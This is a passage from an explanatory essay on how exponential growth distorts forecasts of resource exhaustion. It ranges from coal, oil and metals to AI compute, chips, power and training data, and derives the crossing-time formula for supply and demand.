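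Later forecasters had better data on present use but still misjudged growth. Electricity use in American data centres had nearly doubled between 2000 and 2005, and in 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency forecast that it would double again by 2010. Eco-Business' *Data centers’ power use less than was expected* reported Koomey's finding that use had risen by 36%. Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* summarises a later Berkeley Lab study, which lowered this figure to 24% and found almost no growth after 2010.

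| Period | Total growth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | nearly 90% | 13.7% | 5.4 years |
| 2005–2010 | 24% | 4.4% | 16 years |
| 2010–2014 | 4% | 1.0% | 71 years |

The centres used about 70 billion kilowatt-hours in 2014. At the growth rate of 2000–2005, they would have used about 170 billion.

Demand for computing kept growing during the slowdown. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet and colleagues, 2020) found a similar plateau worldwide. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarises those results, reporting that data centres used 194 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2010 and 205 in 2018, a rise of 6%. Over the same period, the number of "compute instances", or virtual machines, rose 6.5-fold. Operators ran more virtual machines on each server and spent less power on cooling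 and other overheads, mostly by moving work from small data centres to very large ones.

Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, calls it a common error to multiply future demand by today's energy per unit. He points out that network equipment draws power according to the number and speed of its ports, so its energy use isn't proportional to the data it carries. On Mills's figures for 1999, if Internet traffic had doubled every year while energy per megabyte stayed fixed, the Internet would have needed about 80 times the whole American electricity supply in 2009.

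But extrapolating from the plateau was no safer than extrapolating from the boom. Tasoff (2020), in *The World's Data Plan*, reported that the researchers warned government and industry against complacency when the results came out. The world's data centres used 205 TWh in 2018, an average of 23 gigawatts. By July 2026, AI computing alone was drawing tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

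### How the measuring window changes AI's growth rates

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had been growing 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave 2.5x a year since 2024. Both figures measure growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. They differ mainly because the first period includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales grew roughly 6x that year.

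The quarterly figures behind the January estimate already show the slowdown. Sales grew 5.9x between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, but only 2.9x between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. A single growth rate fitted to the whole period lies between the two.

The October figure of 2.5x is below the bottom of January's confidence interval. This can happen without any miscalculation, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting one steady rate to the data since 2022, not the possibility that the rate was changing. A forecaster who assumes that quarterly sales will grow 3.3x a year expects them to be 36 times today's level in three years. At 2.5x a year the forecast is 16 times, and at 2023's rate of 6x it is 216 times. It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI finds some signs that it is, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull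 before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The data's coverage can also change within a window. The January data include chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, and these chips make up a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of that year. Some of the jump from the previous quarter therefore comes from better record-keeping, although Epoch AI expects this to have little effect on the fitted rate.

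Another pair of figures can seem contradictory because one measures the growth of a stock and the other the growth of a flow. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7x the amount installed in 2024. If the stock was 1 at the start of 2025, companies added 2 during that year and about 0.74 the year before. So the stock had grown nearly fourfold in 2024, and its growth rate was falling towards that of new installations.

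Growth rates measured over very short periods are the most likely to mislead planners. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is equivalent to growth of 16x a year. But much of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful chip, which Broadcom can't repeat every quarter.

A modest difference in growth rates becomes large when it compounds. Epoch AI's central rate for training compute is 5x a year, with a range of 4x to 6x. After five years, compute is 1,024 times as large at 4x, 3,125 times as large at 5x (about three times the 4x result) and 7,776 times as large at 6x. Starting from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4, these rates lead to about 5 × 10²⁹, 1.6 × 10³⁰ and 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, respectively.

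The growth rate has much less effect on when compute will reach a given size than on how large it will be in a given year. Training compute reaches a thousand times its present size after 4.3 years if it grows 5x a year and after 5.0 years if it grows 4x a year, a difference of about eight months. A planner choosing the size of a power station for a given year therefore needs to know the growth rate more precisely than one who only wants to know roughly when the present supply will fall short.

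### Why the numbers don't sound wrong

Most people are poor at judging exponential growth by eye. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to extend series of numbers or graphs by intuition. In one series, a pollution index rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000 after another five years. In such experiments it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. They did worse when growth was faster, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

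Later researchers found the same bias outside the laboratory. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff tested a representative sample of Americans, paying them for accurate answers, and estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether. People with a stronger bias tended to have saved less. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, Americans tended to see the growth in cases as linear. Unlike in Wagenaar and Sagaria's study, instructions about the bias improved people's estimates.

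This bias would help the coal advertisements, because a reader who hears "500 years" and "5% growth" may take only a little off the 500, when the right answer is closer to 70. The same bias may have protected the Internet claim from doubt, even though investors there believed in too much growth. "Doubling every three months" sounds merely fast, and few people would have believed it if they had worked out that it meant a 17 million-fold increase in six years.

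### What a sound statement gives

A useful estimate of how long a resource will last gives the stock, the present rate of use, the growth rate and the period over which that growth was measured. It also gives a range, because the stock and the growth rate are uncertain. In 1976, a planner could have written that the United States had 340 to 1,436 billion tons of coal left and mined 0.665 billion a year. If output stayed level, the coal would last between 511 and 2,159 years. If output rose to a billion tons a year by 1985 and then stopped growing, it would last between 342 and about 1,440 years. If output kept growing at the planned 4.6% a year, it would last between 70 and 101 years. A newspaper could print all of this in a short paragraph and let readers decide which case to believe.

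AI chips aren't used up the way coal is, so a planner who quotes a growth rate for them has to specify whether it describes the chips already installed or those sold each quarter. Manufacturers sold the equivalent of about 3.9 million H100s in the third quarter of 2025. After two years, quarterly sales would reach about 24 million if they grew 2.5x a year, the rate since 2024, or about 42 million at 3.3x, the rate since 2022. Stating the period behind each rate lets readers see that the higher figure depends on the boom of 2023.

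## Why have many predicted dates of exhaustion been missed?

Bartlett warned that the expiration times in his tables "are not predictions of the future". They are rough estimates of how long a known quantity of fuel would last if steady growth continued. Over the following decades, both the known quantity and the growth rate changed.

Forecasters have often left out these conditions. Around 1910 the U.S. Geological Survey warned that the country was running out of crude oil and should save it for lamps and lubrication. About ten years later a Michigan professor predicted that drivers would abandon their cars at the roadside for lack of fuel. An article from the International Association for Energy Economics recalls both warnings.

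### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a Shell geologist whose oil estimates Bartlett used, proposed a more realistic path for production than growth that stops overnight. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) begins with two facts about any finite resource. Production is zero before extraction begins and zero again after it ends, and the area under the production curve equals the total amount ever produced. Production must therefore rise to at least one peak and then fall, and an estimate of the total limits the area under the curve.

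Hubbert estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total, of which Americans had already used slightly more than 50 billion. Output was still rising, but it could grow for only a few more years if the remaining oil was also to cover a long decline. He put the peak at about 1965. Raising the total by 50 billion barrels, as much as eight East Texas oil fields, delayed the peak only to about 1970.

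Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, notes that Hubbert drew these curves by hand and adopted a formula only later. It was the logistic equation, in which Q is cumulative production, U is the ultimate total and k is the growth constant at the start:

dQ/dt = kQ × (1 − Q/U)

While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Growth slows as Q rises, and production peaks when Q is half of U. For a given early history, doubling U delays the peak by exactly one doubling time, so a third more oil should delay it by about 0.4 of a doubling time. American oil output doubled every 8.7 years between 1880 and 1930, which makes the delay 3.6 years, close to the five years Hubbert read off his drawing.

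American oil output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels, then declined for 38 years to 1.8 billion in 2008. The timing made Hubbert famous, but it matched his second curve, which assumed a total of 200 billion barrels. His own estimate was 150 billion, and AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* describes the extra 50 billion as an arbitrary addition.

Bartlett accepted Hubbert's curve and wrote in 1978 that American production "can only go downhill", apart from small bumps such as Alaska. That held until companies learned to extract oil from shale and similar dense rock by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock with water under high pressure. (This oil is already liquid, whereas producers would have to heat the oil shale in Bartlett's tables to get oil from it.) Output passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or 5.0 billion barrels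 a year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than the larger of Hubbert's totals. Hubbert also forecast that world production would peak around 2000, but it exceeded 30 billion barrels in 2014, according to Science News' *The Oracle of Oil*, well above his curve.

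Deming argues that Hubbert's method never had any predictive value, because Hubbert conceded that a production curve could have several peaks. Illinois, one of his own examples, had two. Within about five years of 1905, drillers there found the oil that surface geology could reveal, and output then declined for a quarter of a century. In 1937 they began using the seismograph, which locates oil-bearing structures deep underground, and by 1940 output had reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois, but he drew a single peak for the whole country.

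Deming's verdict is too harsh for the first half-century of Hubbert's forecast. A planner who trusted Hubbert in 1956 would have been right about the 1970 peak and about nearly four decades of decline. But the curve described only the oil that the methods of the time could reach. Hubbert expected better recovery techniques to make the decline gentler, but he did not allow for a technique that would reverse it.

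A peak in production also doesn't prove that a resource is running out. Output of Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal, rose and fell in an almost symmetrical curve, but plenty is still in the ground. Deming cites an analysis by the geologist Peter McCabe, who found that output fell because customers stopped buying anthracite.

### Reserves and resources

The U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* defines a mineral resource as a concentration of material in the Earth's crust that people can extract at a profit now or might be able to in future. Reserves are the part of a known resource that would be profitable to extract today. An ore body can therefore enter the reserves because the price rose or a cheaper process came into use, even if no one has found more metal. It can also drop out if the price falls.

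The U.S. Geological Survey compares reserves to a mining company's working inventory. Drilling to prove that ore exists costs money, and a company gains little by proving ore that it won't mine for forty years. Companies therefore prove more ore as they mine, and reserves tend to grow. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tons. Mines have since produced about 712 million tons, and reserves in 2024 were 980 million.

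Meadows and colleagues calculated their exponential reserve index in 1972 from known reserves. The table compares their figures for four metals with recent ones. The recent figures for copper come from *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) and those for gold from *Gold* (Sheaffer, 2026). Those for silver and the platinum group come from *Mineral Basic Statistics* (tas), an unofficial compilation of Geological Survey data whose gold figures match the official ones. The third column gives the year of exhaustion the index implies, counting from 1970, with the year for five times the reserves in brackets.

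| Metal | Reserves in the 1972 list (tons) | Year of exhaustion implied | Recent reserves (tons) | Mine output in 2025 (tons) | Static lifetime then and now (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 280 million | 1991 (2018) | 980 million | 23 million | 36, now 43 |
| Gold | 11,000 | 1979 (1999) | 66,000 | 3,300 | 11, now 20 |
| Silver | 171,000 | 1983 (2012) | 610,000 | 26,000 | 16, now 23 |
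| Platinum group | 13,300 | 2017 (2055) | 76,000 | 360 | 130, now 211 |

All four metals have longer static lifetimes than in 1972, even though mines now produce them about 2.4 to 3.5 times as fast as people used them then. Gold's 11-year figure reflected how far ahead mining companies looked more than how much gold the Earth held.

Meadows and colleagues forecast that most important minerals would be extremely costly a hundred years later, a date still more than four decades away. They did not claim that gold would run out in 1979, but they did quote, without disagreeing, a warning that supplies of platinum, gold, zinc and lead were insufficient to meet demand, and that silver, tin and uranium might be scarce by 2000 even at higher prices. Silver output today is more than twice the rate of use their figures imply.

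Using resources instead of reserves would have improved the predictions less than one might expect. In 1970 geologists put the world's copper resources, including deposits they thought existed but had not found, at 1.6 billion tons. If use had kept growing 4.6% a year, as it was then, that copper would have run out around 2022. Estimates of resources have also grown. An assessment for 2015, which Flanagan cites, gives 1.5 billion tons in known deposits and 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones.

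Estimates can also shrink. The world's coal was once put at about 6,000 billion tons, but Hubbert used 2,500 billion because newer surveys left out thin and deep seams and assumed that half the coal would be lost in mining. Estimates can also go out of date. American Scientist's *Coal Futures* (2007) reports that China's official figure of 52 years of coal was based on a 1992 estimate of reserves. Subtracting the coal mined since then left about 37 years.

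### Prices, substitutes and new supply

Economists object that the expiration formula leaves out prices. They argue that a resource becomes more expensive as its cheapest deposits run out. The higher price leads buyers to use less and switch to substitutes, and it makes poorer deposits and recycling profitable. If this happens early enough, use stops growing long before the stock is gone, and the last of the resource stays in the ground because nobody wants to pay for it.

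Harold Hotelling put the first step into mathematical form in 1931, in his article "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources". Suppose a mine owner can sell a ton of ore today or leave it in the ground. Let p₀ be the profit on the ton now, meaning its price minus the cost of extracting it. If the owner sells and invests the money at an interest rate i, it grows to p₀ × (1 + i)ᵗ after t years. If owners expect the profit on a ton to grow more slowly than that, they sell more now, which lowers today's price and leaves less for later. If they expect it to grow faster, they hold ore back. The two choices are equally good only when

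p(t) = p₀ × (1 + i)ᵗ

Under Hotelling's rule, the profit per ton rises at the rate of interest. If interest is 5% a year, the profit rises by 63% in a decade. William Nordhaus later added a ceiling on the price, set by what he called a backstop technology, which is a substitute available in almost unlimited amounts at a high but known cost. Once the resource costs as much as the backstop, buyers switch. In the ideal case, owners sell their last ton at that moment, and the resource runs out without a shortage.

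The rule assumes that owners know how much of the resource exists and can predict the cost of extraction. Discoveries and better machinery keep changing both the known supply and the cost. If extraction costs fall fast enough, the market price can fall for decades while the profit per ton rises. A falling price is therefore consistent with the rule, and it shows that depletion has not yet outweighed cheaper extraction.

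Good evidence supports the later steps. Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cables, optical fibre in telecommunications and plastic in water pipes. Scrap provides about 30% of American copper. Not every substitution is a response to scarcity, since optical fibre also carries far more data than copper wire. Oil is a recent example of new supply. The American benchmark price rose from an average of $65 a barrel in 2025 to $84 in the first eight months of 2026. Producers in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico need about $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration expects their output to rise 3% this year. That is a modest increase for a 29% rise in price, which suggests that producers can add little within a year.

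Nordhaus's best-known criticism was of *World Dynamics*, a 1971 book by the engineer Jay Forrester that contained the prototype for Meadows and colleagues' world model. In "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973), he objected that Forrester had not drawn the model's relationships from actual data and had made too little allowance for technical progress and substitution. If a model assumes that growth must end in collapse, its results can't be evidence for that assumption. The objection is weaker against the separate chromium model in *The Limits to Growth*, which allowed for better technology and substitutes but still showed mining coming to an end.

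### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether metals would become scarcer. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they bet on $200 worth of each at 1980 prices. If the metals together cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. All five became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Together the metals had lost more than half their real value, even though the world's population had kept growing.

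In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) calculated who would have won Simon and Ehrlich's bet in every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5% of the bets. The decade that Simon won was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and the best for Ehrlich was 1998 to 2008, when metal prices soared. Many textbooks and newspaper columns have nonetheless treated Simon's win as a verdict on scarcity.

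These percentages favour Ehrlich less than they appear to. The 99 periods overlap, so a single boom counts many times, and the series ends during a boom. An earlier comparison, which Kiel and colleagues cite, divided the twentieth century into ten separate decades. Simon would have won the bet in five of them and over the whole century. An average gain of 12.8% in ten years is about 1.2% a year, which is slower than the profit on a ton would rise under Hotelling's rule at any ordinary interest rate.

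The bet was a poor test of exhaustion. As Kiel and colleagues point out, metal prices also move with recessions, wars, cartels and speculation. A metal can get cheaper for ten years while its best deposits run down, or more expensive because China is building cities.

### Larger stocks or slower growth?

Despite this history, one could still defend the exhaustion arithmetic by arguing that a larger stock adds little time unless growth in use also slows. We can test this argument with copper, because we know how much its stock has increased.

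The copper mined since 1970 and the reserves that remain total about 1.69 billion tons, six times the 1970 reserves. If use had kept growing at 4.6% a year, all of it would have run out around 2023, only 32 years after the 1970 reserves alone would have. The world still has copper reserves because use grew by about 2% a year instead. At 4.6%, use would now be around 92 million tons a year, four times what mines produce.

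The same comparison for oil and coal shows that the two causes don't always contribute equally. In the table below, the third column uses the original growth rate with a larger stock, and the fourth uses the original stock with the growth that actually followed.

| Original estimate | Date implied | With a larger stock | With actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 280 million tons, use growing 4.6% a year | 1991 | 2023 | 1997 |
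| World oil, 455 billion barrels, use growing 3.9% | 1990 | 2014 | 1996 |
| World oil, 1,691 billion barrels, use growing 7% | 2000 | 2005 | 2034 |
| American coal, 340 billion tons, output growing 4.6% | 2046 | 2077 | never |

The first oil estimate is from Meadows and colleagues, with the third column using Bartlett's figure of 1,691 billion barrels instead. The second is Bartlett's own, and the larger stock includes his 760 billion barrels of shale oil. World output grew from 16.7 billion barrels in 1970 to just over 30 billion in 2014, or about 1.3% a year. The dates are approximate because yearly use has to be calculated from the static lifetimes in the 1972 list.

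The two oil estimates missed for different reasons. Meadows and colleagues were wrong mostly about the stock of oil, because they counted only reserves of 455 billion barrels, enough for 31 years at the 1970 rate. If output rose steadily between 1970 and 2014, the world produced about a trillion barrels in that time, more than twice what they counted. Slower growth alone would have put off exhaustion by about six years, because growth has little time to compound over such a short period.

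Bartlett's estimate of the oil stock included oil that geologists still expected to find, and the world had not used all of that stock by 2014. His exhaustion date of 2000 was missed because oil use stopped growing 7% a year. Oil exporters raised prices sharply in 1973 and 1979, and buyers responded with smaller cars, better insulation and other fuels in power stations. Higher prices curbed demand, as economists expected, although exporters had raised them for political reasons rather than because oil was running out.

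American oil production shows both causes. Combining Hubbert's figures with Deming's gives about 143 billion barrels produced from 1971 to 2021, compared with the 103 billion that Bartlett's table allowed for the lower 48 states and Alaska. Yet if output had grown 7% a year from 1970, even 143 billion barrels would have run out by about 1990. They lasted because output fell for most of that time and Americans imported the difference, which the world as a whole can't do.

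American coal has lasted longer than predicted because the planned growth in production did not last, not because the stock proved larger. Mines produced 533 million short tons (484 million metric tons) in 2025, according to JPT's *US Sets Record for Energy Production in 2025*. That is 27% less than in 1976, although the Carter administration had planned for a billion tons a year by 1985. Power companies turned to cheaper natural gas, and later to wind and solar power. Output has fallen by an average of 0.65% a year since 1976, and a decline of only 0.2% a year would make even the low estimate of 340 billion tons last forever. If miners had extracted a billion tons every year since 1976, more than 290 billion of that estimate would remain, enough for 600 years at the 2025 rate. The static lifetime that misled newspaper readers in the 1970s is therefore longer now than it was then.

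## Are compute, chips, power and data stocks that run out?

Burning coal uses it up, but most of AI's inputs can be used again. After a training run, the chips and the web text are still there, and the power station can supply the same power the next day. Developers can still run short of all three, because their demand can grow until it equals everything available. The time until that happens is a crossing time, and its formula differs from the one for how long coal lasts.

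### Computing time and chips

Computing time is a flow. An H100 provides 24 chip-hours a day, and unused hours are lost. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, therefore classes cloud computing, like electricity, as a good that can't be stored, and says the same of the tokens that AI models generate. That is true of the service of generating tokens, but a customer can keep the resulting text, such as a program, and use it for years.

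The exchange operator CME Group has designed futures contracts that let companies fix the rent of AI chips in advance. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* gives the unit of each contract as 730 hours on a graphics processing unit (GPU), such as the H100, which is one chip for one month. CME Group's announcement of the contracts compared computing to the oil that "fueled the 20th century economy". The comparison is reasonable for prices, which buyers of both goods want to lock in, but misleading for supply. An oil producer who expects a higher price next year can leave oil in the ground, but an owner who idles chips in October has no extra chip-hours to sell in November. People can also burn next year's oil this year, but they can't use next year's chip-hours early.

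Chips are a stock that production adds to and retirement reduces. *The Fundamental Vision*, a chapter of an ecological economics textbook, defines capital as a stock that yields a flow of goods and services. Chips fit this definition well. They last for several years, so using them for an hour takes almost nothing from the stock.

Retiring old chips has a negligible effect on the stock during today's boom because sales are growing so fast, but it would become important soon after the boom ended. If sales have long grown by a factor g each year, chips older than L years make up 1/gᴸ of all those ever sold. At 2.5x a year, chips more than five years old are only 1% of the total. If sales grew 7% a year instead, they would be 71%. If sales stopped growing, the stock would level off after one chip lifetime, and each year's production would only replace old chips.

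Chips do no computing until someone installs them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

### Power, fuel and text

Electric power is a flow, limited by the capacity of power stations and the grid. A 1 GW station left idle today can't supply 2 GW tomorrow, although batteries and reservoirs can shift some energy by a few hours. The gas or coal that a station burns is a stock, so a gas-fired data centre faces both kinds of limit. The gas field has an expiration time, and the generators, pipelines and power lines have a crossing time.

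Public text is a stock that training doesn't use up. Developers train on copies, so different companies can use the same page, and each can use it again for its next model or several times in one training run. But no dataset can contain more distinct text than exists. Meadows and colleagues described a similar case, in which chromium was perfectly recycled but growing demand would still equal the whole stock after 235 years.

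Ordinary depletion would have exhausted that chromium in 95 years, so choosing the wrong formula would have moved the date by 140 years. At AI's growth rates, the choice of formula barely affects the date. Suppose the stock of text is 100 times the size of the largest dataset, and datasets grow 2.7x a year, the recent rate that Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports. The largest dataset would equal the stock after 4.6 years. If reading destroyed the text, and developers were now using it up at a rate of one such dataset a year, the expiration formula would also give 4.6 years. For a large stock, the two results differ by about (ln k)/k, which is close to zero here because k is 0.99.

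When developers' datasets reach the size of the text stock, the text is still there to train on, unlike the ore in an exhausted mine. But developers can't get a dataset many times larger from the same source.

| Input | Kind of quantity | Does use reduce it? | Formula for the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Flow | No, but unused hours are lost | Crossing time, growing limit |
| Installed chips | Stock that production adds to | Only through wear | Crossing time, growing limit |
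| Electric power | Flow with a capacity limit | No | Crossing time, growing limit |
| Fuel for power stations | Stock | Yes | Exponential expiration time |
| Public text | Stock that grows slowly | No | Crossing time, fixed or slowly growing limit |

Only the fuel is a depleting stock, because it can't be recovered once burned. Epoch AI writes that the headroom of the leading AI companies "can be consumed in just a few years", but headroom is the ratio of available supply to present demand. It can shrink even if no chips are lost, and it can recover if demand slows or factories speed up.

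### Deriving the crossing time

Let D be present demand and S the available supply, in the same units. Let gD and gS be their growth constants. After t years demand is D × e^(gD × t). If the limit is fixed, demand reaches it when this equals S. Dividing by D and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(S/D) / gD

If supply also grows, demand catches up when

D × e^(gD × t) = S × e^(gS × t)

Dividing both sides by D × e^(gS × t) leaves e^((gD − gS) × t) = S/D, and so

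t = ln(S/D) / (gD − gS)

With gS at zero, this becomes the formula for a fixed limit.

The headroom after t years is (S/D) × e^((gS − gD) × t). If supply and demand grow at the same rate, the exponent is zero and the headroom stays constant. If supply grows faster, the headroom widens every year. In both cases, demand that starts below supply never reaches it. With a fixed stock, by contrast, even constant use eventually exhausts it.

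When supply grows faster than demand, the formula gives a negative time. That is the past date when the two curves would have met if both growth rates had always held, so it does not indicate a future shortage.

### A tenfold headroom

Suppose supply is ten times present demand, demand grows 4x a year and supply grows 2.5x. According to Epoch AI, these are about the rates at which OpenAI's computing power grew through 2025 and the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. The tenfold headroom is hypothetical. The difference between the growth constants is ln 4 − ln 2.5, or ln 1.6, because demand gains on supply by a factor of 1.6 each year. The crossing time is

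ln 10 / ln 1.6 = 2.303 / 0.470 = 4.9 years

By then demand is about 890 times its present level and supply about 89 times.

The factor by which demand gains on supply each year is the growth factor of demand divided by that of supply, which is the same as subtracting their logarithms. Demand grows 300% a year and supply 150%. Subtracting these percentages and treating the difference of 150% as the rate at which demand gains on supply gives 2.5 years, which is wrong.

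The table gives the crossing time for demand growing 4x a year. Doubling the headroom from tenfold to twentyfold adds ln 2 / ln 1.6, or 1.5 years. Keeping the headroom at tenfold but raising supply growth from 2.5x to 3x a year adds about twice as much, for a total of 8.0 years.

| Growth in supply per year | Tenfold headroom | Twentyfold headroom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 2x | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |
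| 2.5x | 4.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 3x | 8.0 years | 10.4 years |
| 3.5x | 17 years | 22 years |
| 3.9x | 91 years | 118 years |
| 4x | never | never |

Nobody knows AI's growth rates to within 1%, and near the bottom of the table an error that small can move the crossing by decades, because the formula divides by the difference between the growth constants, which is approaching zero. If supply grows 1% faster than 2.5x a year, the crossing comes five or six weeks later, but if it grows 1% faster than 3.9x, the crossing comes almost 60 years later.

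In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity was growing 3.3x a year, with a range of 2.7x to 4.1x. If demand grows 4x a year, it would catch up with capacity in 12 years at the central estimate, in 5.9 years at the low end, and never at the high end. With the later figure of 2.5x, it would catch up in 4.9 years.

Uncertainty about demand matters less here, because demand is growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4x to 6x a year. If supply grows 2.5x a year, demand overtakes it in 4.9 years at the low end of that range and 2.6 years at the high end.

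When supply and demand grow at nearly the same rate, it is better to quote the headroom and how fast it is shrinking than the number of years until it runs out. If supply grows 3.9x a year and demand 4x, the headroom shrinks by 2.5% a year. Quoting "91 years" instead would suggest far more knowledge of the distant future than anyone has.

### Efficiency and units

Efficiency gains slow the growth in demand for an input. If computing grows 4x a year and chips do 1.28x as much computing per unit of energy each year, demand for power grows by 4/1.28, or about 3.1x a year. In terms of growth constants, we subtract the efficiency gain's constant from gD. Xing applies the same rule to supply, which he writes as a product of several factors, so their logarithmic growth rates add.

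In its 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run using 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It expected hardware to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise only about 200-fold. Over six years, that is growth of 2.4x a year, compared with 4.1x for training compute.

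These three factors affect the calculation differently. Better hardware arrives every year, so its effect is subtracted from the growth rate gD. The switch to lower precision happens only once, so it doubles the headroom without changing the growth rate. Longer runs reduce the power a developer needs at any moment but not the total energy used, so they help with a shortage of power lines but don't save gas. Runs also can't lengthen forever, and Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to train a model for more than a year.

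Efficiency can also raise demand. Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that better steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. If cheaper computing has the same effect, gD falls by less than the efficiency gain.

Training compute is a total and computing capacity is a rate, so comparing them depends on how long a training run lasts. Epoch AI estimates that a single leading run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it is under way. One developer can't use every chip in the world for one run, and the 2024 report put the share available to the largest run at about 26%. That share is about 10 times what a leading run uses now, whereas the world's full capacity is 40 times as much. Capacity grows 2.3x a year and training compute 4x to 5x, so the largest run would reach the 26% limit in 3.0 to 4.2 years if run length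 stayed the same. If runs keep getting 20% longer each year, as they have since 2010, part of the growth in training compute needs no extra chips, and the largest run would reach the limit in 3.9 to 6.3 years.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats supply and demand as independent, but in the chip market they affect each other. In an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and, according to the crossing formula, reaches 100% after 5.6. Growth in everyone else's combined capacity would slow much sooner, from 2.75x in the first year to only 1.3x in the fifth, and then that capacity would start to shrink. Google, Meta and the cloud companies' other customers would probably respond by bidding up the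 price of chips, or manufacturers would build more, and one of the two growth rates would change before the crossing.

Demand also depends on price. When demand at the current price outgrows supply, the price rises and some buyers drop out, so actual use never exceeds supply. A crossing time is therefore a forecast of when a shortage will begin to raise prices. A shortage like this may already be raising them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

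Demand also doesn't always grow smoothly. Xing notes that a popular new application can multiply requests to a model tenfold within days, while a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months. A jump of that size would use the whole tenfold headroom at once, instead of gradually over 4.9 years. It would affect one company's models, not the whole industry, but that company would still have to find the chips.

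### From limits to training runs

Epoch AI's 2024 report instead fixes the date at 2030 and estimates the largest training run that each of these limits would allow by then. All the estimates are in FLOP, so readers can directly compare limits that are usually measured in different units, such as gigawatts of electricity and tokens of text.

For chips, the calculation is a multiplication:

largest run = number of chips × share available × speed per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of training

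Suppose one developer has 500,000 H100s, a quarter of a total of 2 million. Each chip has a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and training achieves 40% of that. In six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, the developer's chips perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI projects the number of chips in 2030 by adding each year's expected production to the existing stock.

The 26% share is the product of two estimates. At the beginning of 2024, Google had the largest holding of AI chips, around a third of the world's total. Epoch AI assumed that a developer would use 80% of its chips for training. It reasoned that running last year's models takes about as much computing as training them did, so if training grows 4x a year, four units of computing go to training new models for every unit used to run old ones. Multiplying the two estimates gives about 26%, with a range of 16%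 to 40%. This is one of the older numbers in the calculation, and chips have become scarcer and companies' holdings have changed since then.

For power, Epoch AI projects the total capacity of American data centres and subtracts what other uses will need. It then multiplies the developer's share of the remainder by the computing that chips do per unit of energy and by the length of the run. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling needs about 1,700 watts, so 1 GW supports about 590,000 of them. In six months they could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ operations at the same 40% utilisation.

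A training run spread across many data centres also needs fast connections between them, so Epoch AI estimates the largest run that both power and bandwidth allow. Because a developer could instead train at a single site, Epoch AI compares this estimate with the largest run one site could support and uses the larger figure.

Converting text into FLOP requires two rules of thumb. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. A model makes the best use of its computing when it has about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that researchers call the Chinchilla rule. With T tokens the best model has T/20 parameters, so

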